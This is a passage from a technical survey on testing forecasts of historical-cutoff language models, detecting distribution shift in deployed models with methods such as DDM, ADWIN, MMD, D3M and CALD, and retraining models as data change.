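A forecasting test needs questions with definite outcomes after the cutoff, and enough of them to separate skill from luck. The published forecasts from talkie are only anecdotes. In answers quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, the model rated a second world war unlikely, though the answers included a warning about tensions between China and Japan. It also predicted that steamships would take ten days from London to New York in 2026, about twice as long as the fastest Atlantic crossings of 1930. A user quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* got a different prediction, that the war would break out in 1936.

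One model can therefore give contradictory forecasts, and anyone who chooses among them after the events will find some that look prophetic. A fair test would fix the questions in advance, ask the model each one many times, and score the resulting probabilities. For talkie, the test would also have to exclude questions about the war because of the leaks.

Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, ran a more systematic test on twelve OpenAI models released between 2021 and 2025. They had each model rate the outlook for about 7,000 American companies. Companies with better ratings tended to have higher share returns over the following month, even after adjusting for the market's own valuation and standard risk factors. The association was about six standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is an average over thousands of companies, so the forecast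 for any one company may still have been unreliable. The result also depends on the models' effective cutoffs being no later than the stated ones, since even a few weeks of later news could help predict a one-month return.

### New ideas and the 1911 test

A model can make a correct forecast by extending a known pattern, but a discovery requires something that is not in the training text. Levine and colleagues tested a modest version of this by asking talkie to write programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s. They gave the model a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. It did far worse than models trained on the web, and its only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. The most interesting solution was a decoding function. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and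 talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, although with 100 attempts the model could also have made the one-character change by luck.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far harder test, which is to train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be easy to recognize because the right answer is known, and if the training data contained nothing from after 1911, the model could not simply be recalling the theory.

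*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models would fail to discover general relativity. On this view, a model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's premises but could not form those premises, because they were neither a pattern in the data nor a consequence of earlier theory. There was also little error to learn from, since Newton's theory fitted almost every observation and astronomers had attributed the main exception, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, to a hidden planet (The Decoder, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*).

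This argument rests on one historical case rather than an experiment, and the date in Hassabis's test weakens it. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which is one of the premises in question. It was also apparent from published work that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly, conflicts with special relativity's limit on speed, so a model could have found a reason to revise Newton's theory without any failed prediction. A 1911 cutoff would therefore mainly test whether a model can combine and develop existing ideas. A cutoff before 1905 would be a much better test of whether it can form the premises.

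No historical model described above is well suited to either version. talkie's cutoff is 19 years too late even for the 1911 version. TypewriterLM's cutoff is much closer, but the model answered only 28% of a set of hard school-science questions correctly, and guessing would give about 25%. Its training text is also almost entirely English, while Einstein's papers were in German.

The Machina Mirabilis project is a more direct attempt to rediscover modern physics. The project trained its base model, GPT-1900, on 22 billion tokens of old text, then on physics texts, then on example conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. GPT-1900 scored 24% on the same science questions, no better than guessing.

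GPT-1900's cutoff is less strict than its name suggests. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and a separate version exists to avoid this. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the foundation for the project's physics reasoning models, gives a cutoff of 1905 for the physics texts. That is late enough to include Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts, so a model that suggested the same thing might only be repeating it.

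Post-training can also leak knowledge of a discovery. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers during training, and acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. In a discovery experiment, a judge that rewarded agreement with modern physics would steer the model towards relativity even if all its training texts predated 1911.

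## Detecting a shift after deployment

How soon anyone can detect a harmful shift depends mainly on when the true outcomes arrive. Users of a mail filter may correct a wrong label within minutes, but the lender in the earlier example waits 90 days to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. Until outcomes arrive, a monitor can't measure the model's errors directly and has to use the inputs and the model's predictions, which are much weaker evidence of harm.

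### Tracking the error rate

The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks a model's error rate, p, and the standard error of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases so far. It updates both after each case and stores their values from the point where p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and signals drift when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

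Suppose a model's error rate is lowest after 900 cases, with 90 errors. The minimum rate is 0.10 and its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 900) = 0.01, so the method warns when the error rate plus its standard error reaches 0.12 and signals drift when the sum reaches 0.13. After 1,600 cases the model has made 200 errors. The rate is 0.125 and its standard error is 0.008, so the sum is 0.133 and the method signals drift.

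The overall rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, but the model made 110 errors in the last 700 cases, a rate of 15.7%. A long record at a lower error rate dilutes recent errors in this way, which slows detection. The mail filter's error rate rises from 20% to 45% under concept drift. If errors arrive exactly at these rates, the method needs about 110 new messages to signal the drift when 1,000 came before it, and about 330 when 10,000 did.

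Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids most of this dilution by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results and considers the ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than

√(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)), where n = n₀ + n₁,

it drops the older part. While the error rate is constant, the chance of dropping data at any one step is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, ADWIN detects the mail filter's drift after about 100 messages if 1,000 came before it, and after about 110 if 10,000 did.

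The drawback is that ADWIN is less sensitive to small changes, because it requires a larger difference to account for the many cuts it tries. In the example with 1,600 cases, the error rates before and after case 900 differ by 5.7 percentage points, but the formula requires 12.2, so ADWIN would not detect the change.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is worth tracking as well as the error rate. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 studies of clinical models over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that checked it, while discrimination, the ability to rank high-risk patients above low-risk ones, got worse in only three of 12. If a disease becomes half as common, a monitor that tracks only discrimination can miss the problem, because the model can still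 rank patients correctly even though every probability it gives is about twice as high as it should be.

### Checking after every case

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single check. With twenty independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating the test on a growing set of data raises the chance more slowly, but a false alarm is still certain if the checks continue forever.

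Some tests stay valid however often anyone looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet against the claim that the model is still fine. Suppose the mail filter's error rate should be at most 20%. Start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.4 after each error, and multiply it by 0.9 after each correct label. At an error rate of 20%, the expected multiplier is

0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,

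so the bet makes no money on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. A monitor can check the stake after every message and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If the error rate is 45% from the start, that takes about 32 messages.

Old data also slow detection here. After 1,000 messages at the normal error rate, the stake has typically shrunk so far that the same drift takes about 210 messages to detect. Restarting the bet every month would fix this, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

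The bet also assumes that the normal error rate is known exactly. Supervised risk monitoring, a method from 2022 that Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe and extend, allows for uncertainty about it. The method computes an upper bound on the normal risk from labelled data collected before deployment, and a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. The lower bound holds at all dates at once with a chosen probability. An alarm follows when

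lower bound on average risk > upper bound on normal risk + tolerance.

The tolerance is the amount of harm the model's users will accept, so the method doesn't flag shifts that do less harm than that. With 1,000 labelled cases, a measured error of 20% and 95% confidence, the upper bound is 20% + √(ln 20 / 2000), or 23.9%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the lower bound has to exceed 28.9% before the method flags a shift.

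This guarantee requires no assumption about how the distribution changes, but it applies to the average error since deployment. If the filter works normally for 1,000 messages and its error then jumps to 45%, the true average takes another 250 messages to rise by five percentage points, even before allowing for uncertainty.

### Monitoring with a few outcomes

Labels often cost money, so a monitor may have them for only a small share of cases. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, fills the gap with labels from a second model. These synthetic labels can be wrong, so the method uses the true labels to correct for their errors. In its simplest form, the estimated risk is

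average synthetic loss on unlabelled cases + (average true loss − average synthetic loss) on labelled cases,

where the synthetic loss compares the monitored model's output with the synthetic label. Suppose the monitored model disagrees with 12% of the synthetic labels on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, it disagrees with 14% of the synthetic labels and 20% of the true ones. The estimate is 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%. It is unbiased even if the synthetic labels are poor, because any systematic error in them cancels out. Better synthetic labels reduce the noise, which allows an earlier alarm. The full method also adjusts how much weight the synthetic labels get, using past data only.

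In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. On images that gradually became noisier, the average risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with the true labels alone did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the average risk passed the limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500, and monitoring with the true labels alone did so at about step 530. Using GPT-4.1 instead of a small open model for the synthetic labels moved the average alarm from step 509 to step 450.

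These gains are modest, since most of the delay remained. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current data. User complaints don't meet this requirement, because people report errors more often than correct results. The method also can't help the lender, who cannot learn the outcome of a loan before the 90 days are over.

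### Comparing old and new inputs

If no outcomes are available, a monitor can at least test whether the inputs have changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical input. For each value z, it takes the share of old cases at or below z and the share of new cases at or below z. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

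With n cases in each sample, D is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.358 × √(2/n), which is 0.061 for 1,000 cases and 0.0019 for a million. Suppose readings of electricity demand follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 megawatts. A D of 0.061 then corresponds to a change in average demand of about 7.6 megawatts, and a D of 0.0019 to a change of only 0.24 megawatts. With a million readings, the test therefore raises alarms over differences that are real but too small to matter. A monitor with that much data should use a minimum size for D instead of statistical significance.

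The threshold also assumes that cases are independent, but demand in one hour resembles demand in the hour before, so the test will raise false alarms more often than the nominal 5%. Seasonal changes cause further alarms unless the monitor compares data from the same time of year.

Most models have many inputs. Testing 100 of them at the 5% level gives five false alarms on average when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05% per input. Separate tests can still miss a change in how inputs relate to each other. They would miss it, for example, if two yes-or-no inputs always agreed in the old data and always disagreed in the new data, but each was "yes" half the time in both.

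Maximum mean discrepancy compares all inputs together. It uses a kernel k, a function that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less similar, such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale. For old cases x and new cases x′, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + average k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2 × average k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ),

where the first two averages cover pairs of different cases within one sample and the third covers pairs with one case from each. If the distributions are the same, old cases resemble new cases as much as they resemble each other, and the expected result is zero. For the two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 0 and 1 and with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within each sample and 0.368 between them. The result is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40. To judge whether a value is significant, the tester shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many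 times and checks how often the shuffled data give a value as large.

A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The tester trains it on half the data from each period and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the periods have the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance. With 1,000 held-out cases split equally between the periods, an accuracy above about 53% is significant at the 5% level. The inputs must exclude the date and anything that reveals it, such as a serial number, which would let the classifier separate the periods perfectly even if nothing relevant had changed. The classifier also identifies the cases that look most typical of the new period, which people can inspect.

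Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods in *Failing Loudly*, an influential early study. They simulated shifts in two sets of small images by adding noise and removing examples of one class, among other changes, and varied the size of the new sample from 10 images to 10,000. The best method ran a pretrained classifier on the images and compared its ten outputs instead of thousands of pixel values. To check whether a shift was harmful, they suggested labelling the images that looked most typical of the new data and measuring the model's accuracy on those. Their shifts were artificial, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method works best on data that change over time.

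### Why input data alone cannot show harm

A test can establish beyond doubt that the inputs have changed and still leave open whether the model has become worse. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give an exact formula for the difference. For each combination of input and true output, let r be its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. Let ℓ be 1 if the model gets that combination wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

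change in error rate = expected value, over the old data, of (r − 1) × ℓ.

Cases the model gets right add nothing to the error rate, because their loss ℓ is zero. The error rate changes only when probability moves between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, while a test of the inputs responds to movement anywhere.

The formula accounts for the rise in the mail filter's error when the share of messages with links fell from 50% to 20%. The ratio r was 0.4 for legitimate messages with a link (5% of the training data) and 1.6 for spam without one (15%), so the error changed by

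−0.6 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = +6 percentage points.

If the share of links rises to 80% instead, the two ratios swap and the error falls by six points. Both shifts change the input by the same amount, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.3 for each. Under the concept drift from the first section, the share of links stays at 50%, so the statistic is zero, but the error rises by 25 points.

Someone who knew that only the inputs had changed could calculate the new error from the old labelled data, which give the error rate for each kind of message. But the inputs cannot confirm that the relation between input and output stayed the same. *When to Trust a PFN* tests this limit directly by leaving the inputs of ten datasets alone and scrambling the meaning of the labels, which reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten, the paper's detector did no better than it did with no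 shift. On the tenth, it reacted to a slight change in the inputs that the sampling procedure had introduced by accident.

Tests of the inputs also raise many alarms about shifts that do little harm. In the same paper's main comparison, a monitor based on maximum mean discrepancy raised an alarm essentially every time on five of seven shifts that reduced accuracy by less than five points or improved it.

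### Using the model's own predictions

More recent methods try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by examining how firmly the data support the model's predictions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M. The last layer of their model represents a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one. The monitor works as follows:

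1. Take a batch of held-out cases from the old data and draw many alternative sets of predictions for it.
2. For each set, calculate the share of cases on which it disagrees with the model's usual predictions, and record the highest share.
3. Repeat this for many old batches, to learn how high the figure goes when nothing has changed.
4. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if its figure is higher than, say, 90% of the old ones.

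The reasoning is that alternative predictions will disagree most in cases where the training data offer little guidance, and that the model is likely to be wrong in those cases. After deployment, D3M needs neither outcomes nor the training data, which matters in hospitals with strict privacy rules.

With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected 69% of harmful shifts on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on images of tissue samples. Detectron, an earlier method, detected 82%, 83% and 96%, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. D3M's results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart-disease records. Small batches were unreliable on those records, where the average detection rate fell from 38% to 25% when the batch size doubled from 10 to 20.

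A test on hospital records is closer to ordinary change over time. The researchers trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added more and more older patients to the test data, performance dropped and D3M detected the change about as well as the best rival methods. D3M's guarantees assume that disagreement rises when performance falls. That assumption fails if the relation between input and output changes while the inputs look familiar, because the alternative predictions then agree with each other and are all wrong.

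*When to Trust a PFN*, which has some of the same authors, adapts the idea to tabular foundation models. These networks learn from millions of synthetic datasets and can then make predictions for a new table from its labelled rows without further training. The paper's main method, CALD, briefly retrains the network's output layers to stay correct on a small set of old labelled cases while disagreeing with its original predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so the loss on the old cases stays high. When the new cases differ, the network can meet both goals and the loss falls, so CALD raises an alarm if this loss is unusually low. With fixed settings, a 5% significance level and 50 old batches for comparison, the chance of a false alarm on an unchanged batch is at most 7%.

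CALD alone detects that the data have changed, but not whether the change is harmful. An appendix therefore adds a second signal, the drop in the model's confidence. This is the average probability that the model gave to the correct labels in the old data, minus the average probability that it gives to its top choice in the new data. The combined detector raises an alarm only if both signals do. The table gives averages over seven shifts that the researchers classed as harmless and eight that they classed as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points.

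| Alarm rule | No alarm on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 50% | 80% |
| Drop in confidence alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both together | 83% | 77% |

The second signal removed many false alarms but made detection slightly worse. It helped most on records of hospital readmission for diabetes, where CALD alone always raised an alarm and the combination never did. On a bank's marketing data, the combination was no better than CALD alone, because the model's confidence dropped although its accuracy fell only slightly.

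The table also shows that using the drop in confidence alone led to more correct decisions than using the combination, and it takes far less computation. Anyone considering a more elaborate detector should first compare it with this check. The check relies on the model's confidence being trustworthy, so it will miss a shift that leaves the model confident but wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this trustworthiness cannot be verified on new data without labels.

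### Population changes and data faults

Recorded data can shift even when the world has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity might fall because people are listening less, or because the software failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros.

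A real change in user activity and a recording fault can produce identical inputs. Suppose that 20% of users are normally inactive, and that half of inactive users and 10% of active users leave. If the inactive share really rises to 60%, the share of users who leave rises from 18% to 34%. If a fault instead records half of the active users as inactive, the recorded inactive share also rises to 60%, but the share who leave stays at 18%. A model that predicts a 50% risk for users recorded as inactive is correct if the rise is real. If the rise comes from the fault, only 23% of those users leave, so the prediction is more than twice the actual rate.

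Methods that estimate performance without outcomes usually assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that the recorded inputs have changed while the outcomes have stayed the same. Leest and colleagues tested both methods on estimating a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. When users' behaviour changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When a fault changed the records, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. When both happened at once, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming no change in performance was off by only 0.06.

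Their solution is to record how the software produced each input, for example whether it matched a user to the right records and how old the data were. Engineers can then reproduce a known fault on old labelled data, reweight those data using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and run the model on the result to estimate its current performance. Repeating the test without the fault estimates how much repairing it would improve performance. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

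The method assumes that engineers have identified the fault and that the outcome still depends in the same way on the inputs used for reweighting and on the rest of the data, so it cannot reveal concept drift. It still makes sense to look for faults first, because a faulty record is often easier to confirm than a change in behaviour, and retraining a model on faulty data could make it worse.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

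Every detector needs a threshold, and a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false alarms. Suppose people label 400 random messages a day for a filter whose normal error rate is 20%. The daily error rate then has a standard error of two percentage points. A threshold of 23.3% gives a false alarm on 5% of normal days, and a threshold of 26.2% gives one on 0.1%. The table shows the consequences of each threshold, using the normal approximation.

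| Threshold | False alarms a year | Average wait if error rises to 25% | Average wait if error rises to 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3% | 18 | 1.3 days | 3.7 days |
| 26.2% | 0.4 | 3.4 days | 46 days |

The stricter threshold detects a large rise about two days later than the lower one, and a small rise about six weeks later. Which threshold is better depends on the costs of false alarms and late detection. Suppose a false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time and there are two real shifts a year. If each shift raises the error to 25% and costs $2,000 a day until someone notices, the lower threshold costs about $23,000 a year and the stricter one about $14,000. If each raises the error to only 22% and costs $800 a day, the lower threshold costs about $24,000 a year and the stricter one about $74,000.

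Pooling more data per check helps detect smaller shifts sooner but can delay the detection of larger ones. With one check a week on 2,800 messages, and the same 0.1% chance of a false alarm per check, the average wait to detect a rise to 22% falls from 46 days to about 21. But a rise to 25% at the start of a week goes unnoticed until the week ends. A monitor can run both checks, but it will then raise the false alarms of both.

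People who receive too many false alarms also start to ignore them. Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem, known as alert fatigue, for D3M and suggest that users consider it when choosing the batch size. There is no standard for how much deterioration should count, and Guo and colleagues found no agreed threshold in the clinical studies they reviewed. A reasonable starting threshold is the error rate at which people would stop using the model or begin to update it.

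Late outcomes add to any of these delays. The lender waits 90 days to learn a loan's outcome, so a threshold that detects a shift two days sooner helps little. Monitoring an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed first payment, would save far more time, as long as it still predicts default as well as it used to.

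## Updating a model as the data change

When a shift makes a model worse, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. Data from after the shift are scarce at first, so the people retraining the model have to decide how much older data to keep. Every method of reusing old data relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

### Choosing a window

Old data reduce noise but bring in outdated values. Take a quantity whose mean drifts by d per step, measured with independent noise of standard deviation s. A forecaster predicts the next value by averaging the last w values. The noise gives this average a variance of s²/w. The values are also between 1 and w steps older than the one to be predicted, or (w + 1)/2 steps on average, so the average lags behind the mean by d(w + 1)/2. The expected squared error is

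s²/w + d²(w + 1)²/4,

leaving out the new value's own noise, which no forecaster can avoid.

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the error is 0.201 for a window of 5, nearly all of it from noise, and 0.265 for a window of 100, nearly all of it from lag. The error is lowest near w = 27, at 0.057. Any window from 20 to 35 gives an error within 8% of that minimum, so a rough estimate of the drift is good enough. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to about six values.

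A straight line fitted to the last 100 values and extended by one step has an error of only 0.041, because it follows the drift instead of lagging behind it as an average does. But if the mean stopped rising 50 steps ago, the line's error rises to 0.057, while the error of the 27-value average falls to 0.037. The best amount of past data therefore depends on the kind of change the forecaster expects, as well as its speed.

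### Recent or cumulative training data

Developers of large models also have to choose how much history to train on. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut trained on 24 billion events, such as payments and app use, from 26 million customer records. The developers used 25 months of events, from 2023 to 2025, instead of the full history because older events may reflect products and habits that no longer exist, and very mixed data can slow training. They also wanted the period to be long enough to include less common patterns. The model still receives some older facts as inputs, such as the date a customer first added money to the account.

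Thomas and colleagues compared the two policies for language models. For each of several cutoff dates, they trained one model on all the FineWeb text up to that date and another on only the last five years of it. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the following year's text. The five-year window usually gave lower (better) perplexity on general web pages and on biomedical text from PubMed. Neither policy had a clear advantage on arXiv papers.

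A recent test is a good guide to which policy to use. Choosing by the latest yearly score on the target subject gave the better of the two policies in 97% of cases. Choosing by a five-year-old score was no better than chance for web text (51%), but about as reliable as using the latest score for PubMed and arXiv.

Recent data also helped in later stages of training. Thomas and colleagues gave their models a little extra training on PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. Training on text from five years earlier always gave worse results than training on current text. The newest year was best in every PubMed comparison, but in only 12 of the 18 arXiv comparisons.

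In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to name the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, using a fixed number of labelled examples. Taking all the examples from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities by an average of 2.6 percentage points, a useful gain for anyone paying experts to label data. For pretraining, though, they advise against discarding old text and suggest sampling it less often as it ages.

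### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A schedule suits steady change. Suppose retraining costs $2,000, and each day of age adds $10 to the daily cost of a model's errors. Retraining every T days then costs an average of

2,000/T + 10 × T/2

dollars a day, which is lowest at T = 20. If the same damage comes from one sudden change a year, most of the scheduled updates are wasted, and it is cheaper to wait for an alarm from a monitor.

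Retraining after an alarm depends on the monitor detecting the change and on having enough new data to learn from. Often there are not yet enough data when the alarm sounds. In the mail filter example, ADWIN detects the concept drift after about 100 new messages, of which about 50 contain links. Only 40% of messages with links are now spam, but in a sample of 50 there is a 6% chance that more than half are. If that happens, a filter refitted to those 100 messages would keep the outdated rule. Waiting for 200 messages with links reduces the chance to about 0.2%, but keeps the old filter in use for longer.

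Recurring drift is a reason to store old models and data. If December's buying habits return each year, last December's model may be a better starting point for this December than this November's model.

### Weighting old cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, old cases can stand in for new ones once they have the right weights. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each old case by

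w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the density of its input in the new data divided by its density in the old data. Inputs that have become twice as common count double. The weighted average loss on old data then has the same expected value as the loss on new data, provided that P(y|x) is unchanged. Only the inputs of the new cases are necessary, so the method works before any outcomes arrive.

A classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones, like the one used earlier to test for shift, can estimate the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of old and new cases, an input to which it assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

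Weighting changes the fitted model mainly when the model is too simple to be accurate for every input. Suppose a café sells 10 iced drinks on cold days and 30 on hot ones. Half the days in the old data were hot, but 80% will be hot in the coming season. A model that can predict only one number learns 20 from the old data. Weights of 0.4 for cold days and 1.6 for hot days move its prediction to 26, the correct average for the new season. A model that has the temperature as an input learns 10 and 30 with or without weights.

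The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new data must occur in the old data. No weight can make up for a kind of case that is missing. Thin overlap is nearly as bad. If a kind of input makes up 1% of 1,000 old cases but 50% of new ones, each of those ten old cases gets a weight of 50. The weighted average is then about as noisy as an unweighted average of 40 cases. (The usual formula for this is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.)

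Importance weighting can't correct concept drift. In the mail filter example, the drift left the inputs unchanged, so every weight would be 1 and the refitted filter would be the same as the old one.

### Giving the model the date

Adding the date as an input lets a model follow a regular change without any new data, as in the experiments on prospective learning.

Cai and Ye turn the time t into waves,

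sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where the period T is a day, a week, a month or a year. The wave with k = 1 completes one cycle per period, and higher values of k allow sharper patterns. This places 31 December next to 1 January, whereas the day numbers 365 and 1 are as far apart as possible. A trainable layer combines the waves, and the designer can add the time itself, on a standardized scale, to represent a steady trend.

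On the TabReD benchmark, this timestamp encoding raised the scores of three neural methods by 0.54% on average. A plain network gained 1.31%, the retrieval model ModernNCA 0.30%, and MLP-PLR almost nothing. Simpler encodings lowered scores slightly, by 0.05% when the timestamp was entered as one number and by 0.39% when it was split into year, month, day, hour, minute and second. Including the year may be part of the problem, since a model can learn a separate adjustment for each past year that doesn't apply to the next one.

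These effects are small, about a quarter of what Cai and Ye gained by changing their validation split. Cai and Ye have some evidence of how the waves help. On a set of insurance records with weekly and yearly cycles, the plain network's internal representation only faintly separated weekdays from weekends, but with the waves added, it separated the individual days of the week.

Using waves and a trend term assumes that the cycles and the drift will continue. The data must also cover several cycles, because with a single year of records, a model can't distinguish a seasonal rise from the start of a long-term one.

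Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2026), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, propose ShifTS, a forecasting framework that corrects for what they call temporal shift before it addresses concept drift. To address the drift, it looks for patterns that are the same in the look-back window and the period to be forecast. They report better accuracy for several forecasting models on multiple datasets.

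### Continued training with replay

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to continue training the existing model on new text. The main risk is forgetting, in which training on new data makes a model worse at older material. Replay reduces forgetting by mixing some old data into each update.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared continued training with retraining from scratch on 114 releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. For continued training, they trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first release, then divided the remaining tokens equally among the later steps. The larger continued run used 440 billion tokens in total. They also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, which together used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

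The table shows each model's log perplexity on held-out web pages minus that of the model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a value of 0.1 means about 10% higher perplexity. "Future months" are those after a model's latest training data.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, new data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
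| Continued training, half of each update replayed | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| From scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

(The version with replay also lowered the peak learning rate from one update to the next, so that later updates changed the parameters less.)

Replaying old text almost eliminated forgetting, but the model trained only on new data did best on future web pages. A developer who cares only about new web pages has little reason to replay old text. Most developers also want the model to do well on old text, because people ask about old events and old software.

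The right amount of replay also differed by subject, because old text helps with subjects that change slowly and interferes with those that change fast. Li and colleagues compared training on new data alone with an extreme form of replay that gave every past month the same share of each update. Lower is better on their measure. Replay raised it from 0.142 to 0.176 on future answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and from 0.175 to 0.238 on documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. It lowered the measure from 0.013 to −0.022 on mathematics questions and from 0.065 to 0.041 on documentation for NumPy, a much older library.

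Continued training saves computation, but its good result comes partly from training on more data. By the end, the continued model had trained on twice as many tokens as the newest model trained from scratch. In runs with equal amounts of data, continued training with replay was somewhat worse than periodic retraining on all three measures. For example, it scored 0.055 on the current month, compared with 0.037 for retraining (lower is better). On 22 general tasks that do not depend on dates, the best continued model in the larger runs scored 50.1, and the newest model trained from scratch scored 50.6.

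### Extrapolating a model's parameters

If a model's parameters change in a consistent direction from one update to the next, it might be possible to predict where they will go. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea along with more cautious ones. They fine-tuned a model on each period in turn, always starting from the previous period's parameters. From the resulting sequence θ₁, …, θₜ they built new parameters for future data in several ways:

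- averaging past parameters, either equally or with more weight on recent ones;
- shrinking the latest parameters towards zero, to αθₜ with α between 0 and 1;
- extrapolating the latest change, to θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

They chose α without using future data, by finding the value that would have worked best for predicting the present from the previous period. They tested the method on monthly news text, for language modelling and summarization, and on four of the Wild-Time datasets.

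No method consistently beat using the latest parameters. Averaging usually did worse. Shrinking helped slightly on the news tasks but not on the Wild-Time data. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model throughout. To see whether a different α would help, Madaan and colleagues tuned it on future summarization data, which would not be available in practice. The best value varied erratically over time and was sometimes negative, meaning that the best adjustment was in the opposite direction to extrapolation.

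A calculation with a single parameter shows why no fixed rule should be expected to win. Suppose the parameter's true value moves by d each period, and each period's estimate has an independent error with variance v. The expected squared errors for the next period are then

- v/2 + 2.25d² for the average of the last two estimates,
- v + d² for the latest estimate,
- 5v for the latest estimate plus the latest change.

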